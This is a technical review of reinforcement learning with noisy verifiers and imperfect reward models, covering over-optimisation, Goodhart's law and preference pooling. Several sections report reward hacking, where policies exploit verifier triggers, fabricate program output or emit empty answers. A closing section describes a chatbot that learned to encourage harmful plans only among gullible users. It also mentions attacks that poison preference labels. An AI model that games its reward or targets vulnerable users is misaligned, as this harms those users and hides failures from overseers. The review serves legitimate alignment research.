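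The direction of learning changed where the equation predicted, but the collapse was much faster than expected. At J = −0.1, the policy should have changed at less than a tenth of the speed of clean training. Rad and colleagues suggest that answers may have grown too long as the model got worse. The software gave zero reward to answers it had to cut off, which would have added false negatives and pushed J down further.

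Verifiers with equal J can also do different amounts of harm. At J = 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. The equation also explains this difference. If a policy is right about 13% of the time and the verifier rejects most of its correct answers, very few answers pass, so the standard deviation of the rewards is small and each pass counts for more. At that accuracy, the equation predicts that learning is more than twice as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives.

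### Does noise affect only the speed?

According to the equation, noise with a positive J changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". The result holds only with unlimited training, no KL penalty and errors that depend only on whether the answer is correct.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence for such tolerance in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the marks for all answers to a random 40% of questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0, which gives J = 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean marks. When they reversed the marks for half of the questions, which makes J zero, training failed.

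A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, fell to 0% on MATH-500 with only 30% of questions reversed, although the equation predicts learning at J = 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weaker reasoning ability. The model may also be unstable under this kind of training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained the same model on code with clean rewards, and its validation score peaked at 0.66 before falling to 0.51.

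The Qwen result may also be weak evidence about verifiers. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for phrases such as "first, I need to" and never checked its answers. Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, although it fell later as the model's answers became too long to finish. Similarly, Gupta and Joshi report that purely random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possible explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. If most of the improvement needs no information from the verifier, adding noise to the verifier cannot remove much of it.

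Plesner and colleagues' experiments on code are less exposed to this problem. They reversed a whole group of answers with probability f, which changed the sign of every advantage in the group. The average advantage was therefore the clean one multiplied by J, which here equals 1 − 2f. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and measured the share of unit tests its programs passed. The score stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean run's 0.89 for reversal rates up to 20%, and was 2 points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the score dropped substantially.

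The same amount of noise lowered scores more when it affected individual answers than when it affected whole groups. With the rewards for 10% of answers reversed one by one, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when the rewards for whole groups were reversed and 0.900 with clean rewards. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite. Individual errors change which answers stand out within a group and the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two training runs per setting.

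Plesner and colleagues also drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so a problem with reversed marks in one pass usually had correct marks in the next. A mistake in an answer key would stay the same in every pass.

When the training budget is limited, slower learning can lower final accuracy. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether extra computation closes the accuracy gap between noisy and clean rewards, using small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. The gap persisted even with many more answers per prompt. This is evidence against a common practical reading of "rate, not fate", but it does not fully test the equation, which predicts recovery after more training steps, not after more answers at each step.

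With a KL penalty, even unlimited training does not close the gap, because training settles where the penalty's pull towards the starting policy balances the push from the reward. A noisier verifier makes that push weaker, so training settles closer to the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy is wrong half the time and η is ten times the penalty's weight. In Rad and colleagues' equation with the penalty added, a perfect verifier leaves about 7% of answers wrong, while the verifier with FP 0.2 and FN 0.3 leaves about 18% wrong.

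*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026) trained with a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes over the data. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors lowered its models' scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may come from leaving out *clipping*, a limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score under noise by about 6 points.

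### Errors that follow a pattern

The equation assumes that a verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is right, but real errors usually depend on other things too. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, checked Qwen3-8B's mathematics answers with a program that required an exact match. The program rejected 64% of right answers in Japanese, 12% in English and 7% in Chinese. It accepted no wrong answers, so J was 0.36 in Japanese and 0.93 in Chinese. The model had put angle brackets around the number in all but one of the 308 rejected Japanese answers.

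A *random error* in the reward is equally likely for all right answers, or for all wrong ones, regardless of what else they contain. A *systematic error* depends on some feature of the prompt or answer, such as brackets. If the policy controls that feature, it can learn to avoid or trigger the error.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors by planting them in a perfect verifier. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract long decimal numbers. The models began at 21% and 16% accuracy. After 500 training steps, they scored as follows on new problems:

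| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random half of wrong answers pass | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| A random half of right answers fail | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Right answers fail if they contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Answers within 10% of the right value pass | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Anything containing "Certainly" passes | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Anything containing "python" passes | 0.6% | 2.0% |

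Systematic false negatives did little harm, because the models learned to avoid whatever caused them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to add repetitive words that fooled the language detector. This works only if the policy can change the feature that triggers the rejection. If a verifier rejects all answers in some subject, for example, the policy learns nothing about that subject.

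Systematic false positives were much worse. With the "Certainly" trigger, the model added the word to answers that were otherwise mostly sound. Soon nearly every answer passed, so the advantages disappeared and learning stopped early. With the "python" trigger, the model wrote what looked like a program and then made up its output.

J does not explain this collapse. Suppose a policy writes 95% of its answers in ordinary prose and gets 20% of those right. The other 5% contain made-up program output and are always wrong, but the verifier passes all of them and makes no other errors. Only 6% of wrong answers pass, so J is 0.94 and the equation predicts fast learning. But a made-up answer always earns 1, while an ordinary one earns 0.2 on average. Training therefore favours the made-up answers, and accuracy can fall from 19% towards zero. J never becomes negative, because every right answer still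 passes. In a real run, the ordinary answers also improve, so the outcome depends on which change is faster.

This race may explain the results when Egashira and colleagues made the "python" trigger work only some of the time. When it worked half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier. A made-up answer then received an average reward of 0.5, so ordinary answers received more once the model got over half of them right. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps.

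The initial error rate is also a poor guide to final accuracy. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted near misses and made it accept them only on one side of the right value. This removed half of the errors, yet the final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. One-sided errors probably teach the model to overestimate or underestimate, whereas errors on both sides leave the right answer in the middle of the accepted range.

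### Which triggers do the most harm?

To find out what makes a trigger dangerous, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. They measured two properties of each phrase before training. One was how often the model already used it. The other was its *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that answers containing the phrase would have under a perfect verifier. This is negative if such answers are more often wrong than other answers to the same question. They give four examples:

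| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |

With the frequent phrase associated with wrong answers, the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of solving the problem. The rarer phrase associated with wrong answers disappeared during training because the model seldom used it and answers containing it initially did worse. The phrases associated with right answers spread along with those answers until every answer passed and learning stopped.

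Gupta and Joshi summarise these results by saying that harm follows the product of the trigger's conditional advantage and its initial frequency. Both factors matter, but their product does not rank the four cases by harm. It is about 0.033 for "to the result", 0.011 for "add the first", −0.008 for "let me verify" and −0.017 for "reason step by". The harmless phrase has a value between those of a phrase that limited learning and one that destroyed it. Egashira and colleagues treat frequency and conditional advantage as two separate factors, which fits these results better.

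How often the trigger appears also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during the experiment, so the trigger had no effect on it. A verifier that is safe for one model can therefore be unsafe for another.

All these triggers were artificial and the task was simple arithmetic, but the pattern held for three random seeds and for a larger model with 32 billion parameters.

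### Wrong answer keys

An answer key can contain systematic errors even if the program that compares answers with it works perfectly. If the key for a question has a random wrong number, the policy will rarely produce that number. Right answers and nearly all wrong ones then fail, so the policy learns little from the question. A key that contains a mistake the policy often makes is worse, because training then rewards that mistake.

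Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Zhu and Kang that used keys of this second kind. The average drop in score across five mathematics benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%. Zhu and Kang also found that 16.4% of the keys they built from a model's wrong answers were right, because the original key was incomplete or the comparison had failed. An experiment with supposedly wrong keys can therefore make training look more tolerant of errors than it is. *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), from the AI group at the investment firm Bridgewater, likewise disputes earlier claims that training on entirely incorrect answers lowers performance by only about 5%.

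### Collapses with real judges

Policies also find triggers that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi report on a language-model verifier that tended to accept openings typical of careful reasoning. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment they cite, 5 of 10 training runs against a yes-or-no judge collapsed. Most of the collapsed policies settled on empty answers within about 170 steps, because the judge often accepted them.

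Larger judge models are not reliably harder to fool. When given single symbols or stock opening phrases instead of answers, Llama-3-70B marked them correct 81% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 15% of the time. These are older models, and current judges may have very different rates.

A weak judge does not always lead to collapse. Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's best score was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The judges differed in both the number and the pattern of their errors, so this comparison cannot show which mattered more.

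Faulty tests can be harmless if the policy does not learn to exploit them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8 points but did not change accuracy on new problems, and false positives did not increase over 800 steps.

Researchers can train a judge to reject known triggers. In one experiment, this reduced the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all the collapses they caused. A new search still found other triggers that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

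### Correcting the reward

If the error rates are known, a simple formula removes the bias that random errors cause. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose a *backward correction*, which turns the verifier's marks into an unbiased reward. For a mark r of 1 or 0, the unbiased reward is

(r − FP)/J

With a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.3, the corrected reward is 1.6 for a pass and −0.4 for a fail. A right answer passes 70% of the time, so it earns 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 on average. A wrong answer earns 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0 on average. These averages match the rewards a perfect verifier would give. However, the rewards for a pass and a fail are now 2 apart instead of 1, so each random error causes a larger disturbance, which grows without limit as J approaches zero.

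GRPO would cancel this correction. It subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so corrected rewards of 1.6 and −0.4 give the same advantages as the original rewards of 1 and 0. Published methods therefore apply the correction after this normalization.

Cai and colleagues also propose a *forward correction*, which reweights the policy update and needs only the false negative rate. They estimate this rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a second, small verifier. When they planted false negatives that depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, their corrections added only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates both error rates from a set of labelled answers. In tests with real learned graders, it gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics.

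Both methods assume that errors depend only on whether the answer is right. Using a single average error rate for Qwen3-8B's answers would correct too little in Japanese and too much in Chinese. The forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys even when it used the true error rates. As of September 2026, Gupta and Joshi had found no test of either method against a false positive that the policy could exploit. There is little reason to expect either to work, because the formula gives every passing answer the same reward, whether it is right or contains the trigger.

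Occasional access to a trusted verifier works better against exploitable errors. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty verifier and a perfect one. When they used the perfect verifier once every ten steps, learning was delayed but no longer halted early. The "python" trigger still caused a collapse at that rate, and preventing it required the perfect verifier every second step. In most cases the models still produced the trigger, but alongside correct reasoning. All answers then passed the faulty verifier, so the models learned only from the steps that used the perfect one.

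## Why can a nearly accurate reward model train a bad policy?

A reward model can have a tiny average error on its training data and still train a bad policy. Policy training raises the probability of the answers that the reward model scores highest, and some of these may be rare answers with scores that are far too high. They barely affect the average error while they are rare, but training can make them common. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an *error–regret mismatch*. The "python" trigger in the previous section worked the same way, since the verifier's J was high until the policy learned to use the trigger.

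### A rare answer with a wrong reward

Suppose 99.9% of the answers in a reward model's training data have a true reward of 0.9, and the model has learned this value exactly. The other 0.1% are all the same answer, with a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 1. The mean error is 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. A policy that maximizes learned reward always gives that answer, so its true reward is 0 and its regret is 0.9.

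A large average error, on the other hand, can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true reward. The model still ranks all answers correctly, so maximizing its reward leads to the best policy.

A few bad raters can cause the error in the rare-answer example. Suppose the model learns each answer's average rating from 100,000 ratings between 0 and 1, and only 100 of them are for the bad answer. Honest raters would give it 0. If bad raters give it 1 in 91 of those 100 ratings, the bad answer's learned reward is 0.91, which is higher than any other answer's. Fewer than 0.1% of the ratings are false, yet the policy that maximizes learned reward always gives the bad answer. If the same 91 false ratings were spread evenly over the dataset, they would shift each answer's average by less than 0.001.

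Attackers can exploit this. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that steer a policy towards a chosen target by reversing a small, carefully selected set of preference labels. An attacker who can add false comparisons but not reverse existing labels may need many more changes.

### How low does the error have to be?

Fluri and colleagues measure a reward model's error as a fraction of the range of true rewards, and regret as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. They call a data distribution D *safe* for an error level ε and a regret level L if every reward model with a mean error of at most ε on D leads to a policy with regret below L.

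Their positive result holds when D includes every action in every situation with some probability. There is then always an error level low enough to make D safe. According to Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper, it is enough that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range J / range R) · D_min · L

Here γ is the discount factor, range J is the gap between the best and worst possible returns, and range R is the same gap for single rewards. D_min is the probability of the rarest combination of situation and action in the data. For a single choice, the formula reduces to D_min·L/√2. In the rare-answer example, keeping regret below a tenth of its range would require a mean error below 0.00007. The actual error on this scale is 0.0011. A language model has so many possible answers that D_min is far too small for the formula to be useful in practice.

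The negative result first fixes the allowed error, ε. The data distribution D is then unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and its actions have a total probability below ε under D. A reward model can give those actions very high rewards and stay within the allowed error if it is right everywhere else.

If there are at least 1/ε such bad policies with no actions in common, no data distribution is safe. At ε = 0.001, a thousand separate ways to answer badly are enough, because at least one of them must make up no more than a thousandth of the data. A chatbot could plausibly have that many. According to Fluri's summary, a harmful answer can come in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space.

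These are worst-case results. A single bad reward model is enough for a distribution to count as unsafe, even if training would almost never produce that model. Deep learning usually does better than its worst case, and nobody knows how many real failures this mismatch explains.

### What a KL penalty changes

With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for the learned reward r̂ is

π(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β)/Z

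where π₀ is the starting policy and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the starting policy gives answers in the same proportions as the data, the odds of the bad answer in the example are

(0.001/0.999)·exp((1 − 0.9)/β)

At β = 0.1, the odds of the bad answer are 0.001001 × e¹ = 0.0027, so the policy gives it about 0.3% of the time and has a regret of 0.002. At β = 0.01, the odds are 0.001001 × e¹⁰ = 22, so the policy gives the bad answer about 96% of the time and has a regret of 0.86.

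The formula depends only on the starting probability and the learned reward, so the penalty suppresses rare good answers as much as rare bad ones. To show the trade-off, suppose instead that 90% of the starting policy's answers are mediocre, with true and learned rewards of 0.5. Another 9.9% are good, with both rewards at 0.9, and 0.1% are the same bad answer as before.

| Penalty β | Share of bad answers | Mean learned reward | Mean true reward |
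|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 6.9% | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 0.02 | 60% | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

As the penalty weakens, the learned reward keeps rising, but the true reward peaks and then collapses. This pattern is called *over-optimisation*.

Fluri and colleagues also prove results for training with such a penalty. If the data cover everything and the starting policy leaves room for improvement under the penalized objective, a low enough error guarantees that the trained policy has less regret than the starting one. But for any fixed error level and penalty strength, large regret remains possible if the actions of a worst-case policy are rare enough in the data. They prove a similar negative result for RLHF with a KL penalty, where the starting policy generates the answers that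 people compare. This result requires every prompt to have at least one bad answer that the starting policy gives rarely enough, which is probably true of language models.

In the original example, at β = 0.1, the bad answer would reach a probability of 99% if its learned reward were 2.05 instead of 1, yet the mean error would still be only 0.002. If the bad answer were ten times rarer, it would need just 0.23 more learned reward to reach 99%, and it would add only about a ninth as much to the mean error.

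The penalty gives real protection when large errors are extremely rare. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a bound that holds for any λ > 0:

mean error under π ≤ (1/λ)·[KL(π‖π₀) + log E₀(exp(λ·error))]

E₀ is the average over the starting policy's answers. The exponential gives large errors enormous weight, so the bound is useful only if the probability of an error falls very quickly as its size grows.

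*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when a reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a huge error falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies achieve arbitrarily high learned reward with almost no KL divergence from the original policy and no real improvement. For a fixed c, such a policy produces answers with a very large learned reward t with probability about c/t. This adds about c to the mean learned reward, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

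Weakening the penalty can raise the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the errors and true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that their errors were too. But they doubt that errors are independent of true reward in practice. In the rare-answer example, the error depends on the true reward, since only the worst answer is scored wrongly.

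### The geometry of Goodhart's law

According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why this applies to learned policies. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps discounted. The possible lists of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and both the true return and the learned return are linear functions on it.

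1. Training starts inside the solid and moves in the direction that raises the learned return fastest. If the angle between this direction and the one that raises the true return fastest is less than 90 degrees, the true return rises too.
2. When the path reaches a face, it cannot leave the solid, so it turns and runs along the face.
3. The new direction still raises the learned return but may lower the true return. Each further turn carries the same risk.

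In the three-answer example, training first replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Once almost no mediocre answers remain, training can raise the learned reward only by replacing good answers with bad ones.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, such as grids, with 30,400 combinations of environment, settings and learned reward. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. They made these faulty rewards by blending random reward functions, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often real reward models fail.

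### Over-optimisation in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large "gold" reward model labels the data in place of people. A smaller model learns from those labels, and a policy trains on the smaller model's scores. The policy's gold score at first rises roughly with the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy, then levels off or falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

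Newer experiments with other kinds of reward also show the gold score falling while the optimized score rises. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on medical questions, using a list of grading criteria as the reward. The policy's gold score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score it was optimizing rose to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell by 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

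A policy can become less accurate even when its KL divergence stays small. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. If that figure is an average per token, the divergence over a whole answer would be much larger. By the end of training, the model's answers were 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, but accuracy on a larger test set had fallen by 43 points.

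A more accurate reward model can train a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used these judges to train story-writing policies. One judge agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and on 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy. In another run, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and ended at 501.

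In their experiments, weakening the penalty from β = 0.1 to β = 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1122. This fits the three-answer example, where too strong a penalty also lowers the true reward. However, the gold model is a learned judge from the same model family, so some of the improvement may reflect shared preferences rather than better stories.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model, the gain in true reward from M comparisons and a KL budget K is at most

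σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving the policy much further than K ≈ log(pM) therefore adds risk without raising this limit. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data's part of the limit by only 37%.

They tested the relationship with M by using reward models to choose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The best achievable gold score closely followed √(log M), even when random noise had reversed about a third of the labels. They did not test false labels concentrated on rare answers.

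### Stopping early

Training could stop before the true reward starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues give a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall if the angle between the learned and true rewards is at most a known θ. The rule stops training when the gain in learned return per unit of movement drops below sin θ times the size of the learned reward. Until then, the return under every reward function within that angle is still increasing.

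The rule prevented the fall in every test, but it also stopped many runs that would have kept improving. On average, it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee holds only if the real angle is no larger than θ, and someone has to estimate that angle from trusted judgements.

Builders can check the policy regularly against a trusted evaluator and keep the best version. A stopping time from one run may not suit the next. With the same reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, and their 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320.

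### Lowering uncertain rewards

*Pessimism* lowers an answer's reward when the reward model is unsure about it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), for instance, subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate that should be large for unusual answers. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several such methods are special or limiting cases of one formula:

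r̃ = −β·log E[exp(−r/β)]

The average is over the rewards the answer might plausibly have. Suppose that two of three reward models give the bad answer a reward of 1 and the third gives it 0. At β = 0.1, the bad answer's adjusted reward is 0.11, well below the 0.9 of the common answers. A very large β gives the average of the three rewards, and a β near zero gives the lowest of them. But if all three models learned from the same false ratings, they may all give the bad answer 1, in which case its adjusted reward is also 1 and pessimism has no effect.

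Pessimism can also remove useful information. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model against a reward model that agreed with their gold model on 85.7% of pairs. None of their runs used a KL penalty. PPO is a standard algorithm like GRPO, and the other methods try to limit over-optimisation:

| Method | Peak gold improvement | Learned improvement at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
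| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Best worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 |

Optimizing the worst-case reward produced the worst results. The penalty in this method depends on the probability of the policy's most likely answer, regardless of which answer that is. This pushes the policy to spread its probability across answers, even those the reward model ranks low. The regret method compares the policy with the best alternative under the same possible rewards, so the reward model's ranking still matters. These results are averages over five runs with one small model, and the regret method's settings were tuned with a stronger reward model, which a builder may not have.

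### Labelling the policy's own answers

New labels address the mismatch most directly because they cover the answers the policy now produces. In the original example at β = 0.01, about 960 of 1,000 new answers would be the bad one. Honest raters would score it 0, and a reward model retrained on these scores would no longer favour it. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) notes that this better coverage requires collecting new preferences during training.

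Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of labelling, retraining the reward model and training the policy. At high KL divergence, the gold score became negative after one round but stayed positive after four. The best approach kept the labels from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original version each time. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

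Restarting mattered because an over-optimised policy was hard to repair. Policies that continued from the previous round's version over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, partly because their answers had become less varied.

Wolf and colleagues used a gold model for all the labels, so every new label was correct by definition. Real raters may misjudge the policy's new answers in the same way they misjudged the old ones. The new labels would then add many more examples that support the wrong reward.

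## What happens when the people giving feedback are of different types?

New labels can repair a reward model only if the people who supply them can be trusted. Most datasets pool the choices of many raters without recording who made which. If raters want different things, the reward model combines their preferences by a rule that nobody chose, and the answer it scores highest may not be the one most raters prefer. A policy that can recognise what type of person it is talking to can also learn to serve most users well and manipulate the few who reward manipulation.

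### How pooled comparisons become a ranking

Most reward models rest on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each answer a score u and assumes that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

P(a beats b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. If one scores 1 point higher, its probability is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

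The model uses one set of scores for everybody. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when people would score answers differently, the learned scores rank answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average win rate against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. The result holds because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and a higher score always means more predicted wins, so answers with more wins must have higher scores.

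Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z in that order, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X:

| Answer | Beats X | Beats Y | Beats Z | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

Y gets the highest score, although most raters rank X first and X beats each of the others head to head. The fitted model predicts that Y beats X in 58% of comparisons, but the true figure is 40%. A policy trained hard on these scores would always answer Y.

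Y is arguably a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but its win depends on how often Z is sampled. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) points out that win rates depend on which alternatives the builders sampled. In our example, if X and Y are equally common and Z makes up less than a fifth of the sampled answers, X comes first, even though no rater has changed their mind. In one of the paper's examples, raising the share of a third answer from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. More data would not help, because the effect remains even with infinitely many comparisons.

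They also looked for the problem in real opinions, using a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people with no party leaning. Borda count put "not too likely" first, although each group ranked it only second or third. The average reward put "not at all likely" first. A modest change in how often each option appeared as an alternative changed which option Borda count put first.

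Anonymous comparisons do not contain enough information to find the average reward, even though it may seem the better target. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns from customers, most of whom are well off and mildly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers the reward of 80% of students by 1 unit each and raises the reward of the rest by 20 units each. The average reward rises by 3.2 units, yet students vote 80 to 20 against mentioning it. The vote would be the same if the minority gained only 1 unit each. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average reward from such votes, and Shirali and colleagues extended the proof to raters who choose with some randomness.

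Borda count also rewards dishonesty. In the three-answer example, supporters of X can help it by claiming to prefer Z to Y. Once slightly more than a third of them do this, Y's average win rate falls below 0.6 and X wins.

Pooling feedback from different raters is safe when their differences act like independent noise with the same distribution for every answer. The learned ranking then generally matches the ranking by average reward. Careless raters may come close to meeting this condition, but a group with a shared taste does not.

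One remedy is to make the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset in which half of the comparisons reward helpfulness and the other half reward harmlessness. They trained reward models without labels showing which half a comparison came from, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the jailbreaks. Scoring answers by the bottom 1% of the predicted range reduced this to 13% in their best version, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to 66%. This is a form of pessimism aimed at disagreement between raters, which more data would not remove. The researchers did not train a policy on the new scores, so the effect on a chatbot's behaviour is unknown.

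### Learning whom to flatter

A policy's input usually contains no information about which paid rater will judge its answer, so the policy can only learn what pleases raters on average. When users supply the ratings, what they write reveals something about the person who will judge the answer, so the policy can learn to answer different types of users differently.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, were the first to show that a chatbot can learn to exploit this. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and had language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to produce more answers like those with a thumbs up and fewer like those with a thumbs down, repeating this until the ratings stopped rising. In one setting, users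 told a chatbot therapist that they felt tempted by drugs, theft or violence. When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

In the next experiment, only 2% of the users were exploitable. Their background text implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful plans in this group while still giving everyone else suitable advice. It also learned to do this when the two groups' backgrounds differed in other ways, so the result did not depend on the word "gullible" or similar wording.

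Some invented numbers show the incentive. Suppose frank answers please 80% of ordinary users and 40% of exploitable ones, while flattery pleases 30% and 90%:

| Policy | Ordinary users (98%) | Exploitable users (2%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always frank | 80% | 40% | 79.2% |
| Always flattering | 30% | 90% | 31.2% |
| Flatters only exploitable users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

A policy that cannot tell users apart should learn to be frank, because flattering everyone would greatly lower its ratings. A policy that can tell them apart does best by flattering only the exploitable users. This gains 50 percentage points among those users but only 1 point overall, which a company watching average satisfaction might not notice.

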